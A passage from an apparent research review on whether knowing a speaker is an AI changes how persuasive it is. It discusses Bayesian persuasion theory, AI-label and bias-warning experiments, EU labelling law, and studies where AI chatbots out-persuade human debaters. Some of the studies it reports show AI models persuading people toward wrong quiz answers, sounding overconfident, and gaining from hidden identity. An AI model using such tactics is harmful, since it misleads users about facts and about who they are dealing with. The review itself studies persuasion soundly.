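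Only some senders can commit in this way. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the US Supreme Court, in *Brady v. Maryland*, required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Other senders who can commit include schools with a fixed grading policy, drug companies that must register a trial before it starts and soft drink makers that run public taste tests. An anonymous forum account has no comparable way to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that their model gives an upper limit on what a sender can gain from communication, since a sender with less power to commit can never gain more than one with full power.

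Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a political leader who wants a firm to invest, and a central bank that reports on the economy. With probability *x* the bank issues its official report, and otherwise it releases whatever message the leader wants. The firm can't tell which it has received. When *x* is 1, the leader is in the same position as the prosecutor. As *x* falls, her situation gets closer to cheap talk, though her goal stays the same.

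The prosecutor's success also depends on what he knows. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge is experienced and knows how common guilt is, while the prosecutor is new and does not. If he designs the investigation for a 30% guilt rate when the true rate is 25%, an incriminating result leaves the judge only 44% sure of guilt, so this small error leads her to acquit everyone. A prosecutor who knew the true rate could have got half of all defendants convicted.

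### Four ways identity can matter

Identity can therefore change influence through the influencer's ability to find and send evidence, its power to commit, and the audience's beliefs about its goals. The influencer's power to reward or punish can also matter, but Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude it by assuming that the sender can't pay the receiver or otherwise change her payoffs.

If only beliefs about goals matter, telling people that a speaker is an AI should change its influence only if it changes what they think the speaker's goals are. Voters should trust a chatbot more than a campaigner if they believe it has no stake in rents, but trust it less if they suspect that its owner has tuned it. If they think an AI and a human expert are equally likely to be honest, the label should make no difference. The models also predict that dishonest chatbots will make an honest one less persuasive,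 since *q* is an average over all the speakers that the voter can't tell apart.

The ability to find evidence should give AI systems an advantage when there are many relevant facts that the listener can check, which is one reason to measure claim density. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, a speaker who knows more has more to disclose, but an invented statistic is only cheap talk. Knowing the audience should also help, as it would help the inexperienced prosecutor. An AI system with a user's personal data should therefore do better than one without it.

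However, a rational listener should be less persuaded by a fact if she knows the speaker could have found one to support either side. Suppose a human campaigner who looks for a study in favour of rent caps finds one 90% of the time if caps work and 30% of the time if they don't. An AI system that searches more thoroughly finds one 100% of the time if caps work and 90% of the time if they don't. A voter who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that caps work after the human produces a study, but only 53% confident after the AI does. If she mistakes the AI for a human, its study should make her 75% confident, and it will nearly always find one. The AI's advantage should therefore be larger when people don't know they are talking to an AI, or don't know how good it is at searching.

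Commitment could favour either humans or machines. A company could publish a chatbot's instructions and let auditors check that it follows them, a stronger guarantee than most people can give about their own future behaviour. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracies suggest that training can also make some lies difficult for a model. But these constraints make a chatbot more credible only if listeners know about them and believe that the operator won't quietly change the system, so an unaudited chatbot should be no more credible than its owner.

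Speaking in public can also make a speaker more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a result by Farrell and Gibbons about a sender with two receivers. If the sender can be truthful with each of them in private, it can also be truthful in public, but the reverse doesn't hold. An adviser who wants tenants to think a rent cap is strict and landlords to think it is loose would mislead both in private. In public, a lie that had the effect he wanted on one group could have the opposite effect on the other, which may keep him honest. Chatbots mostly talk to people one at a time, so they usually lack this source of credibility.

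A chatbot alone has little power to reward or punish anyone, beyond giving or withholding approval, but its operator may have much more. An employer's AI assistant can recommend a policy to workers who know that the employer reads the transcripts, and a government's assistant may help decide who receives a benefit. To use rewards or threats, an influencer generally has to find out whether people complied, and software makes that easy. The operator's position should therefore have a large effect on how much the assistant influences people.

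### How real listeners differ

In all these models, the listener's average belief after hearing the message must equal her starting belief. In the uncertain-goals example with *q* at 0.5, the voter hears "yes" 75% of the time and moves to 0.67, and hears "no" 25% of the time and moves to 0, for an average of 0.5. If real audiences reasoned like this and knew how speakers chose their messages, no influencer could reliably move them in its preferred direction. Yet the policy messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested did move readers in the intended direction. Those readers may have responded rationally to arguments that were better than they expected. People may also fail to correct for the fact that an advocate would have argued the same side anyway.

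People who play the cheap-talk game for money in a laboratory share more information when their goals are closer, as the theory predicts. They also share more than it predicts for a given bias, which *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes as a persistent finding. One explanation is that people dislike lying, and another is that they differ in how far they think ahead. In the paper's experiment, most of the truthful messages in strategic communication were the senders' best responses to their beliefs about their opponents. Telling the truth can be a good strategy if the other player may not see through a lie, or may not believe one.

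Blume and colleagues discuss a model in which senders have some reason to avoid lying and only some receivers are naive, meaning that they take messages at face value. Senders exaggerate, and sophisticated receivers subtract the exaggeration and learn the truth, but naive ones are misled. Blume and colleagues suggest that receivers may be naive because believing what people say usually serves them well. That habit could serve them badly with a new kind of speaker. The councillor may have learned her adviser's bias over many years, but few people know how a company has tuned its chatbot this month.

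The calculations are also unrealistic for most topics. An economist writing about persuasive AI on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A voter thinking about rent caps doesn't have a list of every way the housing market could turn out, with a probability for each. She may trust a speaker because he sounds like her brother, which is a form of referent power that these models don't include.

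These departures can make a speaker's identity matter too little or too much. Listeners who take words at face value will pay too little attention to who is speaking, so a label may have no effect on them even when it is useful evidence about the speaker's goals. Listeners who dislike machines may react to an AI label even when it gives no evidence about goals. If an experiment finds that a label has no effect, that result alone therefore can't show whether people thought the two speakers had the same goals or never considered their goals.

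## Experiments that change what people are told about the speaker

Most experiments of this kind follow the design of *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss. They gave American students articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students saw an article attributed to a source they generally trusted, and others saw the same article attributed to one they distrusted. The submarine article was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss measured the share of students who moved toward the article's position, minus the share who moved away. Immediately after reading, this net share was 23% for the trusted sources and about 7% for the distrusted ones, although the students had learned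 the facts equally well from both.

The same words therefore had different effects under different names, which counts against the goals-only claim. But this doesn't show why the names mattered. A student in 1951 could doubt that *Pravda* knew much about submarines, or that it wanted to tell Americans the truth about them.

When Hovland and Weiss asked again four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, so the two were about level. Psychologists call the rise the *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument but stop connecting it with the speaker. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by playing students a talk on juvenile delinquency and, three weeks later, reminding some of them who had given it. The reminder restored the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers.

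Later meta-analyses pooled the results of many studies. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research*, found that changing the source explained about 9% of the variation in persuasion, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.6. That average covers only studies that reported significant effects, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that distrusted messages gained influence over time mainly when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first. The gain was also larger when people learned about the source after the message. Someone who finds out only afterwards that an article came from *Pravda* has already taken in its arguments without knowing to challenge them.

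### Human and machine labels

Recent experiments usually test the label "AI". Gallegos and colleagues found only a small, non-significant gap between an AI expert label and a human expert label, but both labels could still have changed how people read the messages. A third group, which saw no author label, helps to settle this. In that group, 39% guessed that a human had written the message, 31% guessed AI, and the rest were unsure. Messages with the AI label moved readers 0.11 points more than unlabelled messages, with an interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

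The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes and studying geoengineering, which should have made it easier for a label to matter. There were signs of a penalty for AI in some comparisons with the human expert. Among older readers, the AI label lowered the effect by 3.13 points, with an interval from 0.46 to 5.80. When the researchers dropped people who hadn't believed their label, the overall gap grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of significance. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that labels may have unusually little effect on factual, logical messages, and they expect a larger penalty for AI messages that try to sound human. That seems likely, because it matters more who tells a story about being evicted than who quotes a statistic about rents.

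Boissin and colleagues tested the label in conversation, where a partner's identity might matter more. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. They then chatted for two rounds with a partner described as either an AI or an expert. The partner used a more human style in half of the chats. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

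However, "expert" could mean a human or an AI. In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group indicated that they thought their partner was human and 21% suspected an AI, while the others wrote too little to tell. The dropout rate was also higher in the expert group (47.5%, against 42.7%). The result held when the researchers counted everyone who left as unpersuaded, and also when they excluded those who had suspected an AI.

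Ballot and colleagues used a similar method and got a different result. Participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that they believed was either an AI or a person, described as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 5.88 points more with the supposed human, nearly twice the fall under the AI label. It didn't matter which of the three the person was said to be. The researchers had expected people to accept correction more readily from a machine, because they thought being wrong in front of software would be less embarrassing.

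This is the strongest evidence that an AI label can weaken persuasion, but it has a serious problem. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Judging from the published statistics, this removed nearly a third of the human-label group, leaving about 180 people. Doubters may well have been harder to persuade, and the AI group had no comparable exclusion. If none of the 87 changed their minds, including them would shrink the human label's advantage from 5.88 points to about 1.7. The researchers found that the excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and starting belief, but that reveals little about how suspicious they were.

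If the difference is real, the topic may explain it. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about the source when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots had worsened since the earlier experiment. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and in a statistical model this difference in ratings accounted for 3.86 points of the 5.88-point gap. People gave these ratings after the chat, so they may have called a partner neutral because they had come to agree with it. But if the ratings do explain the gap, the AI label worked partly by changing what people thought the speaker wanted.

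Other evidence is also mixed. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they were attributed to a human expert. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found no consistent advantage for human or AI sources.

### A chatbot from a rival country

A national label suggests a speaker's loyalties as well as its origin. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot. An introductory text called it either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. The chatbot was GPT-4o in both cases. Over three rounds, it argued against each person's existing view on whether national security requires some government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

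The conversations moved people about 10 points toward the chatbot's position (*d* = 0.59), with no significant difference between the two labels. Before the debate, though, people had less of what the researchers call human-like trust in the Chinese model. They were less inclined to think it honest or concerned for their welfare (*d* = 0.26), but thought it equally competent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may treat a chatbot as a tool and judge its arguments without caring much about its character.

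People also treated the two chatbots alike during the debates. They disparaged the AI or its origin in only 10 of the 1,209 replies, about equally often under each label. Concessions were about three times as common in the later rounds as in the first, again with no difference by label.

This counts somewhat against the idea that perceived goals determine how persuasive a speaker is. In the uncertain-goals example, listeners who think a speaker is less honest should change their views less. These participants thought the Chinese model was less honest but changed their views about as much, although the difference in trust was fairly small. This may be partly because they could assess most of the arguments themselves, and partly because China had no obvious interest in whether Americans thought social media made people stupid. A Chinese chatbot arguing about Taiwan might have been less persuasive.

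### Warnings about bias and aims

DiGiuseppe and Robison asked ChatGPT to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They compared three warnings with no warning. The first said that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, but didn't specify a direction, and it had practically no effect. The second said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and it reduced persuasion by 23%. The third and strongest added Altman's political ties and the photograph, and it produced the 28% reduction, with an interval from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one.

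The first two warnings are especially useful to compare because they differed only in that the second told people whose side ChatGPT might be on. Both included advice to be careful with it. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less trust in AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more in their conversations with ChatGPT. There was no clear sign that they stopped listening or dismissed whatever it wrote. This fits what political scientists call motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to defend their own side's beliefs.

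A more rational explanation would be that people gave less weight to a speaker that might be misleading them. But consider a Republican who supports rent control. She is warned that ChatGPT leans left, and it then argues against rent control. If she were reasoning only about its bias, she should find the argument more credible, because it is a surprising one for a left-leaning speaker to make. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers accounted for whether the misconception fitted the person's party. This suggests people were reacting at least partly to which side the speaker was on, rather than working out how its bias would affect what it said. People can also notice a model's slant and still move toward it.

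A speaker can also reveal its aim without seeming to belong to the other side. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) started from a chat in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory the participant believed, and changed one feature at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard chat and by 9.1 points when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. After adjusting for starting beliefs, disclosure reduced the effect by an estimated 1.79 points, but the interval ran from a 6.11-point reduction to a 2.48-point increase, so there was no clear difference. Calling the exchange a debate made no clear difference either.

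Changing the content mattered much more. In another version, the AI still said the theory was false and tried to persuade people, but it was instructed not to use evidence or reasoned argument. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, and the adjusted loss was 7.17 points. An AI instructed to inform rather than persuade did as well as the standard one. These results support the view that people were responding mostly to facts, which is consistent with Raven's idea of informational influence.

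Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that the chats reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. Among people with fairly low trust, the chats still reduced belief by 10.7 points.

### How much the labels changed

Taken at face value, these results suggest that labels saying what a speaker is have little effect, while a warning that the speaker is on the other side has more. To see how well the evidence supports this, we can divide each difference by the persuasive effect in the same experiment. For example, for the two expert labels that Gallegos and colleagues compared, this gives 1.04 ÷ 9.74, a reduction of about 11%.

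| Study | What people learned about the speaker | Compared with | Change in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model | No label | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model | A human policy expert | −11% | −30% to +8% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI can be biased, no direction given | No warning | −2% | −17% to +12% |
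| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to change your mind | The standard introduction | −16% | −56% to +23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Its training data favours the other party | No warning | −23% | −35% to −9% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's political ties | No warning | −28% | −40% to −16% |
| Ballot and colleagues | An AI | A human | −43% | −67% to −19% |

Most of these intervals are approximate, because they treat the overall persuasive effect as if it were known exactly. They support part of the pattern. An AI label on a policy message, compared with no label, probably doesn't reduce persuasion by anything like 28%, and neither does a vague warning about bias. But the experiment could easily have missed a 28% loss from disclosing the aim to persuade, because a loss had to be at least 6 or 7 points or so, more than half of the whole effect, to have an 80%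 chance of being detected. The result from Ballot and colleagues doesn't fit the pattern, unless the exclusions explain it or people took the AI label as a sign of bias.

The nationality experiment needs a separate check, since a Chinese label might seem like the sort of hostile cue that ought to work. Liu and colleagues ran an equivalence test with a margin of *d* = 0.28, the smallest difference their study could reliably detect, and the result fell within it. But the whole effect of the conversation was only 0.59, so the margin is 47% of it. A reduction of 28%, like the one from the strongest party warning, would be:

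0.28 × 0.59 ≈ 0.17

The test therefore counts against a Chinese label that halves persuasion, but not against one that reduces it by about a quarter.

Liu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no difference, but this is less decisive than it sounds. The alternative hypothesis, that the label has some effect, allows for differences of a standard deviation or more, far larger than anyone would expect from a label. A small real difference can therefore fit "no difference" better than it fits the alternative. With 403 participants, the same formula gives only about 20 even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

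It is more informative to compare no effect directly with a 28% reduction. The published test statistic implies an observed difference of about *d* = 0.10 between the labels, with a standard error also of about 0.10. If *z*₀ is the distance in standard errors from the observed difference to zero, and *z*₁ is its distance to a reduction of 0.17, then:

support for the reduction over no effect ≈ exp[(z₀² − z₁²) / 2]

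The answer depends on which model did better, and the test statistic doesn't show that. If the American model did better, *z*₀ is 1.03 and *z*₁ is 0.62, so the data are about 1.4 times as probable under the reduction as under no effect, which is hardly evidence either way. If the Chinese model did better, *z*₁ is 2.68, and the data are about 21 times as probable under no effect as under the reduction.

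The transcripts make a hidden reduction less likely. GPT-5.5 rated how far each reply agreed with the chatbot's position, without seeing the label. Its ratings showed that people moved equally far under both labels, and the result held with a narrower margin of 0.20. But the ratings were only modestly related to the changes people reported. The exclusions also add some doubt. Liu and colleagues dropped 40 people who couldn't recall the model's name or country, and the final groups had 181 people for the American model and 222 for the Chinese one. That imbalance could be chance, or the memory check may have removed more people from one group than the other.

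So a Chinese label probably doesn't halve an AI's persuasiveness, but it could still reduce it by a quarter. The contrast with the party warnings may be partly due to sample size. There may also be a real difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many Americans find a foreign rival more remote than the opposing party.

### Laws that require AI labels

Governments have begun to require labels for AI content, partly in the hope that people will examine it more carefully. The main European rules are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text that they publish to inform the public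 on matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), but not Article 50 as a whole. Generators already on the market did get some extra time to add the machine-readable marks.

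The label experiments suggest that these notices will do little to weaken persuasion. Human-written text will usually carry no label under such laws, so the most relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label, and Gallegos and colleagues found practically no difference between the two. The exception for reviewed text will limit the effect further. If a campaign asks an AI to write its 200 words on rent caps, then edits them and takes responsibility for them, it need not show voters a label.

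A label can also mislead people about which claims to believe. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China eight posts about food and health, styled like those on the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all the posts. Half were accurate and half were based on common rumours, and some carried a red notice saying the content appeared to be AI-generated. The notice led people to rate the accurate posts as less credible, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and the false posts as more credible.

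The researchers' explanation is that the notice makes people think of machines as objective, so they check less. They suggest adding a notice when nobody has independently verified the content, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. But the notice may instead have made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in an earlier test found credible, and false ones that people mostly doubted, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings toward the middle and produce the same result. The study also measured credibility rather than changes in belief about food or health, and people can find a text less credible without being less persuaded by it.

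The party warnings, a stronger kind of label, did weaken persuasion. But ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was correcting beliefs that most economists reject, so the warnings left more people with the misconception. Regulators who use such labels to make people resist AI propaganda may also make them resist accurate corrections, unless the labels give some information about whether the content is true.

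Nearly all of these results come from ratings made immediately after the message, so they can't show whether a label's effect lasts. The older research suggests that a distrusted message can recover some of its influence as people stop connecting it with its source. Article 50 requires the notice no later than the first interaction or exposure, which is probably better than a disclosure at the end. But the notice won't help much if someone copies a chatbot's answer into a family group chat and leaves the notice out, because readers there may never learn where the answer came from.

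Article 50 also doesn't require a chatbot to reveal whose interests it serves, although that is closer to the information that did reduce persuasion. Separate EU rules, which have applied since October 2025, require political advertisements to name their sponsor. But if a foreign state runs a chatbot that talks to voters about rents, the Article 50 notice only has to tell them that they are talking to an AI.

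## Experiments that change the actual speaker and hide who it is

Label experiments leave the actual speaker unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the speaker in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and involved 6,923 persuadees, 295 human persuaders and six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a policy, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

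The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. They moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, 5.6 points further than laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters had researched the issues beforehand and practised persuading about five real people each. The team also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and gave them the issues a week in advance. The canvassers raised support by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

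These persuaders had the same task, the same chat window and the same pool of persuadees. The humans probably didn't just care less, since the best of them could win £1,000 bonuses and their results didn't get worse over successive conversations. Influencers with the same goal therefore had different amounts of influence. The simple goals-only claim rules this out unless fast writing counts as part of an influencer's means.

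The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Persuadees talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each persuadee could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. In an earlier version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. In the November 2026 version, Claude's effect is more than three times the canvassers'.

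Claude had instructions to use only one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But persuadees also rated it above the canvassers on six others. The largest gap, 15 points, was for helping people plan how they would give. The higher ratings may be partly a halo effect, because someone who has just given away 80 pence is likely to think well of whoever asked for it.

### Slowing the AI down

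Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters because the systems wrote more than five times as many words per reply and took almost no time to do it. To test this, they included an AI limited to about the debaters' pace in the second experiment.

The targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply came from the debaters' performance in the first experiment. The delay was easy to add, but the length was harder to control, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. So the team reset each model's target every day to bring its overall average to the right figure by the end. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected, then:

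next target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a target of (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words.

The debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them, reviewing their own record and seeing what the AI would have written at key moments. The full-speed AI still out-persuaded them after this, but the slowed AI only tied with them, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). This counts against the slowed AI having an advantage of even 2 points, less than half the AI's original lead over debaters.

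Persuadees' ratings fit the throughput explanation. Slowing the AI lowered by nearly 12 points each their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. The slowed AI was less persuasive even though persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

Whether the persuader was a human or an AI made a difference, mainly because an AI can write much more in the same time. Once the AI lost that ability, being a machine had no detectable effect. The weaker version of the goals-only claim predicts this result for influencers with equal abilities. The result goes against the simple version, because few influencers outside an experiment would slow their AI down.

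A tie can also result from differences that cancel out. The slowed AI may have known more about pensions than the debaters, while the debaters may have been better at judging what a particular person cared about. The throughput match was also inexact, because the team matched length on average rather than reply by reply and used targets measured before the coaching, which may have taught some debaters to write faster or say more.

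### Claims as the explanation

Higher throughput might help an AI persuade people because long answers contain more information, look expert or wear people down. Hackenburg and colleagues think the information matters most. To test this, they used software to pick out the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for about 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

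The team then predicted each persuadee's final attitude from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. At the same number of claims, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI systems excluding the slowed AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1), and 1.4 points more persuasive including it (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference was significant, but a human could still be up to about 3 points more or less persuasive than an AI that makes as many claims.

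However, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised speed and length together, not claim density. The number of claims fell as a result, but so did the amount of everything else a long reply can hold, such as examples and answers to objections. Persuadees also affect the number of claims. Someone open to changing her mind may ask more questions, which draws out more claims, and she might have changed her mind just as much without them. A better test would have an AI write replies of the same length at the same speed with different numbers of claims.

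The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 13 points, and averages over hundreds of conversations are much easier to predict than one person's change of mind. The study had only five kinds of human persuader, so the pattern among humans rests on five points at most. The team also told every model in these three experiments to persuade by giving information, because earlier work had found this to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. The number of claims may therefore partly measure how well a model followed its instructions. An AI instructed to tell moving stories might persuade people with far fewer claims.

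Other experiments give clearer evidence that facts persuade than that more facts persuade better. Costello and colleagues found that an AI arguing against conspiracy theories lost most of its effect without evidence and reasoned argument, but showed no detectable loss when it used half as many words and a third fewer claims. That cut in claims is only about a third as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the cut from 37 claims to 12, so any loss might have been too small to detect.

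The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the result encouraging because it suggests that people are reasonable enough to respond to facts, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). He is partly right, but a claim that can be checked may still be false. In these experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had already found, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), that rapid use of information makes AI persuasive and that this can come with lower accuracy. Most people won't stop to check 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, and they may be responding to how well informed the speaker seems. That is closer to French and Raven's expert power than to the power of information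 that people can assess for themselves.

### Guessing who the speaker is

The AI's speed may have revealed what it was, but we don't know how many persuadees guessed correctly. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask them whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part more than once and the question could have affected later conversations.

If persuadees recognised the full-speed AI and trusted it more on matters of fact, then slowing it down removed both its throughput advantage and that extra trust. The label experiments make the loss of trust less likely to be the main explanation for the slowed AI's results, because telling people that a speaker was an AI either had no clear effect or reduced persuasion. If recognition had any effect, it may have made the full-speed AI less persuasive.

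*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has more direct evidence, from an experiment in which people guessed whether their adviser was a human or an LLM. Those with human advisers guessed no better than chance, with 53% thinking their adviser was an AI, and their guess made no difference to how often they were persuaded. Among those with LLM advisers, people who thought they had a human were persuaded in 89% of cases, somewhat more often than people who thought they had an AI. The guesses weren't randomly assigned, so some advisers may have seemed more human because they were persuasive. But the results don't suggest that LLMs influence people because people recognise them as LLMs. Hiding the speaker may even help an AI, since rational listeners would discount its evidence more if they knew how easily it could find evidence for either side.

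### Months later, and outside the chat window

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the persuadees back, about ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the one that included canvassers. By then, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI systems had kept about 15% of their effect and the humans about 5%, but the AI systems' lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

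The immediate difference is probably more important for a campaign that talks to voters the night before an election. A single conversation does little, whoever holds it, if the campaign wants to change what people think about rents over several years. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody tested that here. The team could also no longer detect the effect on donations when persuadees received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. The follow-up wasn't originally planned, and people who return to a survey after ten months may not be typical of the participants.

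The chat format may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. Human persuaders couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer with a folder of prepared answers could deliver far more facts per minute than a debater who has to compose every sentence. A human speaking aloud could also say much more than 54 words in 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that speech and face-to-face meetings differ from text in other ways too, which might make humans more or less persuasive.

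The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and the AI may not outperform friends or doctors whom people already trust. Politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople might do better than the groups in these experiments. The people they tried to persuade were paid participants who had agreed to a long conversation and could give away at most £1. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world, because being able to win a debate doesn't enable an AI to make people listen.

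### Why other comparisons found less

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between LLMs and humans from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference in persuasiveness was almost zero (*g* = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09; *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size). This seems at first to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues.

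But the results varied a lot around that average. About 76% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain, so LLMs probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, before any of the Hackenburg experiments began. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the most recent model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

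In seven of the comparisons, participants read a single message, always under 500 words and usually under 200. This removes most of the advantage of throughput, because the time it took to write the message makes no difference to the reader and a message that short can't hold 37 claims. If throughput is the AI's main advantage, humans and AI systems should perform about equally in these studies, as the slowed AI and the coached debaters did.

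The meta-analysis can't confirm this explanation. The difference between single messages and conversations wasn't significant when tested alone. In an analysis that also accounted for model and topic, LLMs did better in conversations by about half a standard deviation, but that analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. The effects of format and model are also hard to separate, because every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparison used single messages and every Claude comparison used conversations.

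The combined analysis also fits one of its own studies badly. Its estimates imply that Claude should be slightly worse than humans in an interactive quiz:

0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065

The first number is the estimate for a conversation with GPT-4 about health. The other two are the adjustments for the quiz's topic category and for Claude. Yet Liu and colleagues, who ran the only quiz among the seven studies, found Claude clearly better than humans, by about 0.38 standard deviations.

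Topic and access to personal data may matter as well. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents were given the person's age, education and similar details. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. An operator with such data can therefore gain an advantage over one that has the same model and goal but lacks the data.

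### Claude and DeepSeek in a quiz

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, 708 people answered ten questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, and earned money for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned one to push. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans. A persuader with no influence would have scored about 50%, so Claude moved people nearly twice as far from chance as the humans did.

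Claude did better than humans whether it argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) or the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead overall, though it did significantly better than humans at arguing for wrong answers. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues tested the model later and compared it with the humans from the first study. Even so, if one LLM clearly beats humans and another barely does, being an LLM can't be enough to explain the advantage.

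Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so the amount of text could be an obvious explanation here too. But when Liu and colleagues tested several features of the writing together, only the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" significantly explained Claude's lead, accounting for about 1.4 points. They suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding very certain.

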